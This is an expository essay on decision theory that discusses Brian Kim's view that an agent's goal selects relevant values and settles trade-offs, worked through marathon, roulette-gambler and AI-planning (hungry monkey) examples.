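# How an agent's goals determine its rational preferences over outcomes

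## Preferences over outcomes and the question of where they come from

Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind an agent's choices, from how to get to work to whether to pursue a political career. An agent is anything, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. Decision theorists have worked out in detail what an agent should choose once she has preferences over the ways things may turn out, but they have much less to say about why she should have those preferences rather than others. Brian Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, proposes that her goal is part of the answer, because it determines which of the things she cares about are relevant to the problem at hand and how to trade them off. Judging this proposal requires some knowledge of the standard theory.

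### Acts, states and outcomes

A woman has to cross a city at rush hour for a meeting. She can take the subway or a taxi. These are her acts. A state is a way the world might be that does not depend on what she does; suppose that only two matter, clear roads and jammed roads. An outcome, which many authors call a consequence, is what happens to her given an act and a state. With some details filled in, the problem looks like this:

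| | Roads clear | Roads jammed |
|---|---|---|
| **Subway** | on time, standing, $3 | on time, standing, $3 |
| **Taxi** | on time, seated, $30 | late, seated, $30 |

Her beliefs about the states and her desires about the outcomes together determine which act she prefers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, an agent who prefers A to B takes A to be more desirable or more choice-worthy than B. Some economists instead define preferences by behavior, so that whatever an agent chooses is what she prefers. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. One reason to side with them, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, is that people have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as the prizes in a lottery.

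The basic relation is weak preference, which holds when the agent finds A at least as good as B. She is indifferent between them if she also finds B at least as good as A, and otherwise she strictly prefers A. The theory relies mainly on two conditions on this relation. Completeness requires that, for any two options, she either strictly prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C.

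Both requirements have critics. Completeness looks reasonable when someone is choosing among investment portfolios, but much less so when she must compare the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent could fill any gaps in her ranking without breaking the other rules.

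An old puzzle about transitivity involves a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between any two of them, yet she clearly prefers the unsweetened first cup to the very sweet last one. The usual defense of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. She is back where she began but thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can start over. The argument depends on two assumptions that a critic may reject: that her preferences among stamps carry over unchanged to packages of stamps and money, and that every preferred swap is worth some definite sum to her. To work against the coffee drinker, it must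 also assume that she will accept a free swap between cups she finds equally good, though she may just as well keep the one she has. If she does accept such swaps, a dealer can move her grain by grain from the unsweetened cup to the sweetest and then charge her to go back.

Suppose the woman's preferences are complete and transitive, and she ranks the punctual taxi ride first, the subway ride second and the late taxi ride last. When there are finitely many options, preferences can be represented by numbers, called utilities, with higher numbers for better outcomes, if and only if they are complete and transitive. Any numbers in the right order will do, such as 2, 1 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0. But these ordinal utilities are not enough to compare the taxi with the subway when she is unsure about the roads. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of a jam, the taxi's average utility is 1 with the first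 set of numbers and 5 with the second, while the subway's utility is 1 with both.

A ranking of the outcomes does not show how far apart they are. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the distance with lotteries. The woman chooses between the subway ride for certain and a gamble between her best outcome and her worst, and the chance of the best is raised until she is indifferent. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, and she becomes indifferent when the chance of the best is 3/4, the subway ride has utility 3/4. The taxi is also a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, so its expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by probability) equals the probability she gives to clear roads. On the orthodox theory she should prefer the act with the greatest expected utility, so she should take the taxi only if she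 is more than 75 percent confident that the roads are clear. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so utilities of 5 for the best outcome, 4 for the subway ride and 1 for the worst outcome lead to the same advice.

This calculation does not explain why the woman becomes indifferent at 3/4. Had she minded crowds more, she might have become indifferent at 1/2, and the theory would have applied equally well. Dietrich and List (2010) argue more generally in *Where do preferences come from?* that rational choice theorists treat an agent's preferences over fully described outcomes as fixed and given from outside the theory. On this standard picture, a traffic report can change which act the woman prefers, because it changes what she expects each act to bring about. But it cannot change how she ranks being late with a seat against being on time without one, and the theory does not explain that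 ranking.

### Hume and the criticism of ends

Many decision theorists see no defect here because they hold a view of reason that goes back to David Hume. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". He thought a passion can be unreasonable only when a false judgment accompanies it, and that even then the fault lies in the judgment. On this view, one may correct the woman's belief if she wants the taxi because she wrongly thinks the roads are clear, but not her preference if she would simply rather be late than stand. The economist Maurice Allais, whom Kim cites as a modern case, held that ends are wholly arbitrary and need only be consistent.

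On the Humean view, one can criticize a preference only for resting on a false belief or for not cohering with the agent's other preferences. The first criticism is of the belief, so coherence is the only standard for preferences themselves, and John Broome has questioned whether a Humean is entitled even to that. The *Treatise* gives some support to his doubt, because Hume's position there is less tidy than the Humean view in decision theory. Hume says it is just as little contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's lesser good, and some scholars, including Robert Sugden, think he did not regard agents as rational even in the thin sense of modern economics.

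Those who want to criticize ends more directly need a case in which someone's preference is mistaken and no belief is to blame. Richard Brandt gave the example of a rich man who grew up poor and still has an aversion to luxury goods. Brandt was convinced that the man could overcome it by reminding himself, firmly and repeatedly, that his situation had changed. But the example does not provide the case Brandt wanted. The aversion may rest on a fear of running out of money, in which case the reminder corrects a belief, as Hume would expect. Or it may have become a settled trait, in which case the man can agree that he is rich and go on disliking luxury with no obvious sign of irrationality.

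This dispute rests on two notions of rationality. Under the thinner one, which Dietrich and List call formal, an agent is rational if her preferences and choices are consistent and she revises her beliefs properly in light of new information. The thicker, substantive notion also concerns the content of her preferences. People use it when they call someone irrational for wanting to ruin himself, even if he pursues that aim consistently. Dietrich and List associate the formal notion with Hume and the substantive one with Immanuel Kant. Kant's hypothetical imperatives concern only whether an agent's means serve her ends, while his categorical imperative tests the ends themselves by whether everyone could adopt them. Economists usually profess the formal notion, but Dietrich and List point out that those who also assume people pursue only their own interest have adopted a substantive theory as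 well, since a generous person's preferences can also be consistent.

In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip make nearly the same distinction in different terms. Structural rationality concerns how attitudes fit together, while substantive rationality concerns responding to the reasons one has. A gambler who bets his life savings on a horse race may be substantively irrational, because there are strong reasons against doing so, even if his attitudes fit together perfectly. One can identify a structural failure without knowing the person's circumstances. If someone intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to take it, her attitudes clash whether or not she would make a good doctor. Not everyone accepts the division. Broome and T. M. Scanlon reserve the word "rationality" for coherence, Ralph Wedgwood argues that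 the two notions are equivalent, and Kiesewetter himself explains incoherence as a guaranteed failure to respond to reasons. For example, no evidence could support both a belief and its denial, so anyone who holds both must hold at least one of them without the support of the evidence.

A preference that conflicts with the agent's own goal fits awkwardly into this scheme. Suppose the woman's only aim this morning is to be on time, yet she ranks a taxi ride that would make her late above the subway. Her ranking can be complete and transitive, so it passes the formal test as decision theorists usually state it. A critic can still fault the ranking by pointing to her own goal, without taking a view about which ends are worth having. Perhaps the conflict is structural, since structural rationality in Kiesewetter and Worsnip's sense covers intentions as well as preferences. A Humean could accept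 such a constraint and still insist that the goal itself is beyond criticism.

### Properties, values and the preferences of the moment

To explain how a goal might affect a ranking of outcomes, we have to consider the outcomes' properties. A property is a feature that an outcome has or lacks, such as being on time. Philip Pettit pointed out that people have desires about properties as well as about particular prospects. For example, a person who prefers her living room pink rather than grey is comparing two states of one room, but if she prefers pink to grey, her preference could apply to any number of rooms.

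Preferences for properties usually come with the condition "all else being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), a man prefers red wine to white, but not when only the red is poisoned. *Everything else being equal* (2009), by Van Benthem, Girard and Roy, distinguishes two readings of the condition. On the "all else being normal" reading, the preference holds in ordinary circumstances but no longer applies in strange ones. On the strict reading, it covers only pairs of wines that differ in color and nothing else. Kim uses the strict reading. He defines a value as a desire for a property, which *ceteris paribus* preferences express. Valuing punctuality, for example, means preferring to be on time rather than late whenever every other detail is the same.

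Values in this sense settle little about how an agent ranks outcomes. Suppose the woman values punctuality, comfort and thrift. These values decide only one of the three comparisons in her problem. They rank the punctual taxi ride above the late one, because the two rides differ only in when she arrives. Between the punctual taxi ride and the subway ride, comfort favors the taxi and thrift favors the subway. Between the subway ride and the late taxi ride, punctuality and thrift favor the subway and comfort favors the taxi. She needs both of these undecided comparisons, and the figure of 3/4, before she can work out what to do.

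Values are also fairly stable. Most people value health or leisure in any situation, and Kim counts such values among a person's background attitudes, the beliefs and desires that last from one problem to the next. He distinguishes these from deliberative judgments, the beliefs and desires a person uses in one problem. Someone may want health more than comfort when choosing a vacation but not in general. Decision theorists have mostly overlooked this distinction because they assume that people bring their background attitudes to each problem. If that were so, any requirement of coherence in a single problem would also apply to everything the agent believes and wants.

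The assumption is empirical, and psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence against it. People often construct their preferences while they deliberate, and the result can vary with time pressure or with the form their answer has to take. Robert Nozick similarly described ordinary deliberation as a process in which people assign weights to their reasons, which have no weights beforehand. On that account, the woman arrived at the 3/4 that morning, for that trip, rather than retrieving it from a set of preferences she already had. On a Sunday trip to a museum, she might well prefer sitting and arriving late to standing and arriving on time, even though she would still value punctuality, comfort and thrift.

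She might describe her goal as getting to the meeting on time without spending much, which sounds like a list of two values. But two people can care about the same properties and weigh them differently. So either a goal is just a set of values and the trade-offs come from somewhere else, or a goal contains something more, and we have to say what that is.

Second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, might play the role of a goal in determining rational preferences. The woman may hate crowds and wish that she did not, much as a lazy person may prefer not to prefer idleness. Her wish seems well suited to determining whether her dislike of crowds should count this morning. It is less clear that it could determine how much punctuality is worth to her in dollars, or why it should have authority over the dislike.

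The demand for coherence might apply only to the problem the agent now faces, or to each problem she could face, taken separately. It might also apply across problems, so that the weight she gave to punctuality on the way to the meeting constrains what she may prefer on the way to the museum.

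## How a goal ranks the outcomes of a marathon

The woman crossing the city could not decide two of her three comparisons from her values alone, and Kim holds that she could decide them if she had a goal. Her goal determines which values are relevant, and those values determine which outcomes she needs to distinguish. The goal also determines how to trade those values off against each other.

### From a goal to a ranking

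Kim argues that adopting a goal requires working out what would satisfy it. Suppose the woman's goal is merely to be on time. Then the only relevant property of an outcome is whether she arrives on time, not whether she arrives sweaty or loses a shoe on the way. The subway ride and the punctual taxi ride, which she used to rank differently, now count as the same outcome. Since the subway gets her there on time whatever the traffic, she can choose it without considering how likely a traffic jam is.

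Other goals require more detail. If someone's goal is to run a marathon quickly, the relevant properties are the possible finishing times, and the corresponding value ranks faster times above slower ones. A goal may also involve several values. Kim imagines someone who wants to implement the best health initiative for a city, by which they mean the one that most improves the city's health while being cost-effective and politically viable.

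Values can conflict, as wealth and leisure do in Kim's example. One person's goal is to keep her weekends free for family and friends and, within that limit, to build as much wealth as possible. She should prefer a modest income with free weekends to a large one that requires working through them. Another person's goal is to become as wealthy as possible, as long as he can have one meal a week with his family and friends. He should prefer the large income, provided it leaves time for the meal. They care about the same things but rank the two lives in opposite ways. Kim concludes that a goal determines a set of relevant values, but not the reverse.

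The goal of finding the best health initiative, as Kim describes it, selects three values but doesn't settle how much political support to sacrifice for a healthier population. Many ordinary goals leave such tradeoffs open, and a person who has one must refine it before she can rank every outcome.

Kim treats goals as partial functions from sets of values to deliberative desires, which are the desires an agent uses in a single problem. A function gives exactly one output for each input it accepts, and a partial function need not accept every input. Presumably Kim's functions are partial because a goal yields no ranking for someone who lacks the values it concerns. Different functions can give different outputs for the same input. For example, the two people with different weekend plans have the same values, wealth and leisure, but their goals produce opposite rankings. Dietrich and List instead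 use a fixed ranking of combinations of properties to settle trade-offs.

### Six outcomes and five rankings

Kim works through his account with the example of a runner who has not trained properly for a marathon and is worried about her health. Before the race she adopts the goal of doing everything in her power to finish, as long as she does not suffer any lasting physical damage. This goal selects two of her values, success and health. To keep things simple, Kim distinguishes two levels of success and three of health, which makes six outcomes:

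| | Healthy | Temporary pain | Permanent damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finishes** | finished healthy | finished in pain | finished damaged |
| **Does not finish** | stopped healthy | stopped in pain | stopped damaged |

There are fifteen pairs of outcomes to compare. The values decide nine of them directly, because two outcomes in the same row differ only in health and two in the same column differ only in success. Transitivity decides three more. For example, finishing healthy is better than stopping healthy, which is better than stopping in pain, so finishing healthy is better than stopping in pain. It follows that finishing healthy is the best outcome and stopping damaged is the worst. Three pairs remain open:

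- finished in pain or stopped healthy
- finished damaged or stopped healthy
- finished damaged or stopped in pain

If these comparisons were independent of one another, there would be eight ways to settle them, but transitivity rules some out. Suppose the runner ranks finishing damaged above stopping healthy. Finishing in pain is better than finishing damaged, so she must also rank it above stopping healthy. And stopping healthy is better than stopping in pain, so she must rank finishing damaged above that as well. This leaves her only one ranking. If she instead ranks stopping healthy above finishing damaged, she can settle the other two pairs however she likes, which gives four more rankings. Leaving ties aside, then, her values are compatible with exactly five rankings. They all start with finishing healthy and end with stopping damaged, and they differ in between:

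| Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | A goal that gives this ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finished in pain | finished damaged | stopped healthy | stopped in pain | finish at any cost |
| finished in pain | stopped healthy | stopped in pain | finished damaged | finish unless it causes lasting damage |
| stopped healthy | finished in pain | stopped in pain | finished damaged | health first |
| finished in pain | stopped healthy | finished damaged | stopped in pain | finish if it costs no more than one step of health |
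| stopped healthy | finished in pain | finished damaged | stopped in pain | avoid all harm, but if that fails, finish |

The runner in Kim's example wants above all to avoid lasting damage, so she should rank the four outcomes without lasting damage above the two with it. Within each group, she should rank finishing above not finishing, and she can use pain to break any remaining ties. This is the ranking for the goal "finish unless it causes lasting damage".

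If a runner's goal is to finish no matter what, she should rank the outcomes by success first and use health only to break ties. Kim says that with such a goal it would be irrational to care more about preventing the mildest pain than about completing the race. One could also read this goal as selecting success alone, in which case the only outcomes are finishing and not finishing, and her health doesn't matter. A runner who puts health first should rank the outcomes by health and use success to break ties. She differs from the runner in Kim's example only in that she would rather stop healthy than finish in pain.

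Kim's ranking differs slightly from the one derived here. He claims, as he does in his dissertation, *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge* (2012), that the values alone determine which outcome is second worst. He must mean stopping in pain, because he treats finishing damaged and stopping healthy as still undecided, and finishing in pain is better than too many other outcomes to be second worst. But the values alone do not place stopping in pain below finishing damaged, since finishing damaged is better for success while stopping in pain is better for health.

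Kim ranks stopping in pain second to last, which gives the fourth ranking in the table. This ranking does not fit the goal he started with. Suppose the runner is in pain at mile 20 and knows that continuing will injure her for life. On Kim's ranking she should continue, even though her goal was to finish only if she could avoid lasting damage. He also says that success matters more than health only when there is no permanent damage, which counts against his ranking too. The mistake does not undermine his theory. If anything, it makes goals look less useful than they are, because the runner's goal has to settle all three open comparisons, not just two.

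### Weights and permissible utilities

Goals are not the only way to state trade-offs. Kim acknowledges the influence of Keeney and Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a book that teaches people with conflicting objectives to probe their own feelings about what to give up for what. In this tradition, analysts usually score an outcome on each attribute, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, write this additive value function as

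v(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ).

Here x₁ is the level of the first attribute, v₁ is that level's score, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and λ₁ is the attribute's weight. The weights add up to 1.

For the marathon, let finishing score 1 and not finishing 0. On the health scale, let being healthy score 1, temporary pain 0.8 and permanent damage 0. With a weight of 0.4 on success and 0.6 on health, finishing in pain has a value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. The three goals discussed above correspond to three choices of weights:

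| Outcome | Finish at any cost (success 0.7, health 0.3) | Finish unless lasting damage (success 0.4, health 0.6) | Health first (success 0.1, health 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| finished healthy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| finished in pain | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| finished damaged | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| stopped healthy | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| stopped in pain | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| stopped damaged | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

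With these health scores, any weight on success above 1/2 gives the ranking for finishing no matter what, any weight between 1/6 and 4/9 gives the ranking for finishing unless it causes lasting damage, and any weight below 1/6 puts health first. A weight between 4/9 and 1/2 gives the ranking that Kim reached by mistake.

Smith and Dyer explain that preferences over three or more attributes have an additive value function if and only if the trade-offs among any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. The marathon has only two attributes, so this theorem does not cover it, but we can check the five rankings directly. The weights above produce four of them. We get the fifth by keeping the weights at 0.4 and 0.6 and lowering the score of temporary pain to 0.2. Stopping healthy then comes second with 0.60, followed by finishing in pain with 0.52, finishing damaged with 0.40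 and stopping in pain with 0.12.

The last calculation is also a problem for Kim's claim that the relative importance of the values, once a goal has determined it, is enough to determine the agent's desires about the outcomes. The same weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give different rankings depending on whether temporary pain is closer to full health or to permanent damage. The weights also depend on which outcomes are possible. If the runner knew that permanent damage was impossible, the health scale would run only from pain to full health, a difference worth 0.12 in the second column of the table. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 would then give success a weight of about 0.77, although she would care about finishing and about pain exactly as much as before. So it is unclear what it means to call health more important than success until we know which levels of health are being compared. The goal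 of finishing unless it causes lasting damage avoids this problem because it specifies the relevant level.

A goal that sounds definite may still not determine how much weight each attribute should get. Smith and Dyer mention a study that used 134 attributes to compare 43 proposed systems for the US Air Force, whose goal was air and space dominance by 2025. The analysts still had to get the project teams to agree on the shape of each attribute's scale, and someone had to assign the weights.

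A goal can rank all six outcomes without determining which risks the runner should take. Suppose that at mile 20 she is in pain, and that continuing means she will finish but may suffer permanent damage. If the values in the second column of the table were her utilities, she should continue as long as the chance of damage is below 5/6. But her goal as stated is also compatible with utilities of 0.9 for finishing in pain, 0.7 for stopping in pain and 0.1 for finishing damaged, which fit the same ranking. With those utilities, she should stop if the chance is above 1/4. Kim's more careful formulation allows for this. Orthodox theory accepts any desires that some utility function can represent, and Kim says that a goal restricts the set of permissible utility functions, without claiming that it always narrows the set to one. For simplicity, he assumes that a goal determines a single complete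 ranking of the outcomes, but he adds that one could weaken even this assumption.

Isaac Levi, a philosopher whose influence Kim acknowledges, had already developed a theory that allows an agent several permissible utility functions. For Levi, an agent's value commitments, such as her moral principles and her aims, limit which utility functions she may use to evaluate her options. When her commitments conflict, she may suspend judgment between the functions that remain, and an option is admissible if it is best according to at least one of them. A runner who is committed to both success and health, and has not resolved the conflict, could treat all five rankings as permissible. Between finishing in pain and stopping in pain, she should finish, because all five rank finishing higher. Between finishing damaged and stopping in pain, either choice would be admissible, because three rankings favor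 finishing and two favor stopping. Levi thus lets her act without resolving the conflict, whereas a goal in Kim's sense normally resolves it, at least for the problem she is facing.

### Does the goal only rename the ranking?

Someone might object that Kim explains nothing by saying that the runner ranks stopping in pain above finishing damaged because of her goal, since her goal is just whatever makes her rank the outcomes that way. Kim's definition invites this objection because he allows any attitude or judgment to function as a goal if it selects the relevant values and determines preferences over the outcomes. A judgment that simply ranks the six outcomes in order seems to qualify. The requirement that her preferences fit her goal would then be empty, because if she came to prefer finishing damaged, we could say that she had acquired a new goal.

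The same objection applies to weights. An analyst who infers the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 from the runner's ranking has summarized the ranking without explaining it. The analyst could instead ask her, for example, whether going from permanent damage to temporary pain is a bigger improvement than going from pain to full health. But answers to such questions do not correspond to any choice she could make, and the economist Mark Machina, whom Smith and Dyer quote, said he would respond to such a question by asking what it meant.

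The answers can also conflict with the person's actual trade-offs. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length in years, with consumption held constant. Asked for the midpoint between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1, she would naturally say 0.6. But she would give up 40 years of a 50-year life to raise its quality from 0.2 to about 0.45, and also 40 years of a 50-year life to raise it from about 0.45 to 1. Measured by what she would give up, the midpoint is about 0.45. An analyst who put 0.6 into an additive function could rank her options wrongly.

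The psychologist Jonathan Baron would not treat a goal as something separate from values. Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, uses "goal" and "value" interchangeably for a standard by which we evaluate outcomes. He sees no important difference between one goal and a set of goals, because if we can evaluate an outcome by each of several goals, we can also evaluate it by all of them together. The marathon example shows that evaluating by all of them together takes more than a list of goals, because success and health can be combined in five ways. Baron could reply that each value comes with a strength, so a set of values already includes the trade-offs. Kim's claim that values do not determine a goal does depend on his narrower notion of a value, which covers only comparisons with everything else equal. But if the runner's values included strengths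 and were stable, she would make the same trade-offs in every race. Kim's theory allows her to put health first in a practice run and aim to finish the Olympic marathon however much it harms her health, without any change in what she values.

A better reply to the objection is that a goal can apply to outcomes the runner has not yet considered. Suppose she learns that she might finish with a stress fracture that would take three months to heal. A ranking of the original six outcomes does not determine where this one belongs, but her goal does. The fracture is not lasting damage, so she should rank finishing with it above stopping healthy. The additive function may reverse that order. If she scores the fracture at 0.2 on the health scale, finishing with it has a value of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is below the 0.60 for stopping healthy. The goal and the weights then give the same ranking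 of the original six outcomes but place the seventh differently, so they cannot both be mere names for the same ranking.

Nobody could hold in her head a ranking of every possible outcome, including the fracture. This is a problem for the objector, who might say that the goal is just a name for that much longer ranking. Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, calculates that if 150 simple features of the world matter to someone, a ranking of all their combinations would have at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He concludes that people must compute their preferences from something more compact. If he is right, a ranking is different from its source. But the source he proposes is a store of numerical values for simple features, which we normally add up, with separate entries for combinations that interact. His example is a dish of ice cream that loses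 much of its appeal if one has to eat a dill pickle first. Pollock's argument therefore supports the claim that the ranking comes from something else, but not that this source is a goal in Kim's sense.

To show that it is a goal, we need evidence of it besides the ranking. One source is what the runner says before the race, especially if she states her goal before anyone asks her to compare outcomes. Baron recommends measuring goals by people's judgments about states of affairs rather than by their choices. This would separate her goal from what she does at mile 20, but not from her ranking if we only asked her to compare the six outcomes. Her behavior can be just as uninformative. She may ask a doctor which pains are a sign of lasting damage, but so would anyone with the same ranking, whatever its source.

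A more direct test would change the runner's goal but not her values. Suppose a coach persuades her to put health first. If Kim is right, she should now rank stopping healthy above finishing in pain, and the other fourteen comparisons should stay the same. If the coach instead persuades her to finish at any cost, only the two comparisons between finishing damaged and stopping without damage should change. The twelve comparisons that her values settle should stay the same whatever the coach says, as long as both values remain relevant. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with marathon runners, but Kim reports in his dissertation that psychologists have found that people weigh the same attributes differently when the task suggests a different aim. He doubts that the aim of an experimental task could justify anyone's ranking of outcomes. He thinks ordinary goals can, and that they help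 justify preferences in the way that task aims help explain them.

With independent evidence of the runner's goal, we could also find that her preferences conflict with it. Kim allows that people can have "brute" preferences that conflict with those their beliefs and desires support. Suppose that at mile 20 the runner finds that she would rather finish with permanent damage than stop. If her current ranking is our only evidence of her goal, we have to conclude that her goal has changed. But if she told us her goal that morning and still endorses it when reminded of it, her preference conflicts with her goal, and we can criticize it on that basis. We can't make that criticism if she says she no longer cares about the damage.

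## A gambler with a target and goals that are met or missed

The runner's goal ranks six outcomes, but many goals divide outcomes into only two classes, success and failure. Kim gives the example of a gambler who decides to win at least three hundred dollars or go home empty-handed. We can calculate which strategy best serves a goal this simple and compare it with the best strategy if she only wanted to maximize her average winnings.

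### Three hundred dollars or nothing

Suppose the gambler arrives with $100, wants to leave with $300, and bets on red at a roulette wheel where 18 of the 38 pockets are red. If red comes up, she gains the amount of her bet, and otherwise she loses it. She wins with probability 9/19, so on average she loses 1/19 of each bet, or about five cents on the dollar.

She could bet one dollar at a time until she either reaches $300 or runs out of money. Or she could play boldly, which means always staking all her money or the amount she still needs, whichever is smaller. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, works out the chance of success for both strategies. The bold gambler starts by staking the whole $100. If she wins, she has $200 and stakes $100 of it, which takes her either to $300 or back to $100. Her chance F of succeeding from $100 therefore satisfies

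F = 9/19 × (9/19 + 10/19 × F),

which gives F = 81/271, or about 0.299. With one-dollar bets, her chance is

((10/9)¹⁰⁰ − 1) / ((10/9)³⁰⁰ − 1),

or about 7 in 10 billion. For ten-dollar bets the exponents are 10 and 30, because she starts with ten bets' worth of money and needs thirty.

| Option | Chance of leaving with $300 | Average money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Not playing** | 0 | $100.00 |
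| **Bold play** | 0.299 | $89.67 |
| **Ten-dollar bets** | 0.083 | $24.81 |
| **One-dollar bets** | 0.0000000007 | less than a cent |

Small bets do badly because she stakes more money in total before she stops, and she loses an average of 1/19 of what she stakes. Bold play lasts about two bets on average, so she stakes about $196 in total and loses $10.33. One-dollar bets last 1,900 rounds on average, so she stakes $1,900 and loses the whole $100 she came with.

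No strategy gives her a better chance than bold play. Siegrist's proof, which follows a book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, shows that she cannot improve her chance by making one different bet and then returning to bold play, and that this rules out a better strategy of any kind. But some other strategies do equally well. For example, she could play boldly for $150, starting with a $50 bet, and then stake all $150 on one spin. Her chance of success is again 81/271, so her goal gives her no reason to prefer either strategy.

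Not playing is the gambler's best option if she wants the most money on average, but her worst if her goal is to leave with $300. The other three options stay in the same order under both goals, because the average money from each is $300 times its chance of success. She can know the odds perfectly and accept either ranking, so the difference comes from her goals rather than her beliefs.

The difference lies in how much she values going home with $100. Let $300 have utility 1 and $0 have utility 0. Then $100 has utility 1/3 if she cares only about the average amount of money she ends up with, and 0 if she cares only about reaching her goal. Bold play is better than not playing whenever the utility of $100 is below 0.299, so she could be quite pleased to go home with $100 and still have good reason to play.

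If any amount below $300 has a utility of exactly 0, the gambler does better to make one-dollar bets than not to play, even though she will almost certainly lose everything. Suppose she has reached $200 and a friend offers her $99 to leave. She should refuse, because $299 counts as failure and she still has a 63 percent chance of reaching $300. Refusing would make sense if she had to repay $300 by morning to a lender who accepts no partial payments. Without a reason like that, it is more plausible that she also cares about other amounts and that her stated goal leaves them out.

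### The hungry monkey

Researchers in AI planning met the same difficulty in a more general form. Their programs search for actions that will bring about a state with certain properties, called a goal. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) argue that giving every success utility 1 and every failure utility 0, the obvious way to connect such goals with decision theory, is too crude. They point out that success and failure each cover many outcomes, and that the agent usually has preferences within each class.

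One example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The outcomes in which it has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how many there are, how good they are, whether it slipped on a peel, and whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas. Suppose it can get bananas for certain by a climb that will break its leg, or with a 99 percent chance by standing on a box. If its utility is 1 for having bananas and 0 for not having them, it should climb, and an observer who judged it only by its goal would find nothing wrong with that choice. The goal also gives no basis for choosing between plans that are all certain to succeed or all certain to fail.

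Wellman and Doyle therefore propose a weaker reading. Let g be the property of having bananas, and let r be a full description of everything else about an outcome. Then g is a goal if

(g, r) ≽ (not g, r)

for every r that can occur both with and without bananas, where ≽ means "is at least as good as". It is a strict goal if, for at least one such r, having bananas is strictly better. The monkey can now prefer going hungry to breaking its leg, because those outcomes differ in more than the bananas.

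A goal in this sense is a *ceteris paribus* preference for a property, which is roughly what Kim calls a value, so it has the same limitation. Suppose the monkey has two goals, to get bananas and to avoid a fall. Wellman and Doyle derive a preference between two outcomes only if the outcomes are alike in every respect that the goals do not mention, and one satisfies every goal that the other satisfies. So the monkey most prefers getting bananas without falling, and least prefers falling without getting bananas. The goals do not determine whether it prefers getting bananas and falling to doing neither. Wellman and Doyle prove that if every combination of the properties is possible, the goals imply no further preferences, because agents who share these goals can differ on any other comparison.

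On this reading, goals combine in other ways only under restrictions. If having bananas is a goal, then having bananas and a dry place to eat them is also a goal, provided we hold fixed whether there is a dry place. But a joint goal does not imply that each of its parts is a goal. Someone who wants a concert ticket and a free evening may not want the ticket if she has to work. A planning program that breaks a joint goal into parts and pursues each separately may therefore pursue something its user does not want.

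Even a single property can be a goal under one description of the outcomes and not under another. Wellman and Doyle consider someone who likes to wear a raincoat in the rain, but not otherwise. If we describe outcomes by whether she wears the coat and whether she is in the rain, neither wearing it nor leaving it off is a goal. But we could instead describe them by whether she wears the coat, whether she wears it while not in the rain, and whether she is without it while not in the rain. With the last two answers fixed, she can put the coat on or take it off only when she is in the rain, so wearing it becomes a goal even though her preferences haven't changed. We can avoid this dependence on the description by looking for a more basic goal, such as staying dry, or by saying explicitly that wearing the coat is a goal when she is in the rain.

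Goals alone don't determine what an agent should choose when they conflict, so *Arguing for Decisions* (Bonet and Geffner, 1996) ranks them by importance. In its example, someone wants above all to fetch the newspaper, then to avoid getting wet, and then to avoid carrying an umbrella. If rain is plausible, she first rules out staying at home, because she wouldn't get the newspaper, and then rules out going without an umbrella, because she might get wet. She therefore takes the umbrella. If she thought rain unlikely, she would ignore it and leave the umbrella behind. The method is easy to follow, but the agent disregards a sufficiently small risk however bad the result would be, and Bonet and Geffner recommend it only for simple everyday decisions.

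### Uncertain targets

The problem with the gambler's goal may be that it has only one threshold and she knows exactly where it is. Suppose she has forgotten how much she owes. She is 20 percent confident that the debt is $100, 30 percent that it is $200 and 50 percent that it is $300, and she only wants to be able to pay it in full. Leaving with $100 gives her a 0.2 chance of having enough, $200 a 0.5 chance, and $300 a chance of 1.

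These chances can serve as her utilities. If she bets $100 once and then leaves, she has a 9/19 chance of ending with $200, so her chance of being able to pay is 9/19 × 0.5, or about 0.237. This is also the bet's expected utility. The table compares three options under this distribution and a second one, in which she thinks smaller debts are more likely.

| Option | Debt certainly $300 | 20% $100, 30% $200, 50% $300 | 40% $100, 30% $200, 30% $300 |
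|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the $100** | 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| **One bet of $100** | 0 | 0.237 | 0.332 |
| **Bold play for $300** | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.299 |

The first column shows the yes-or-no goal, where the gambler is certain what the target is. In the last column she should keep her money, even though she still only wants to meet a target.

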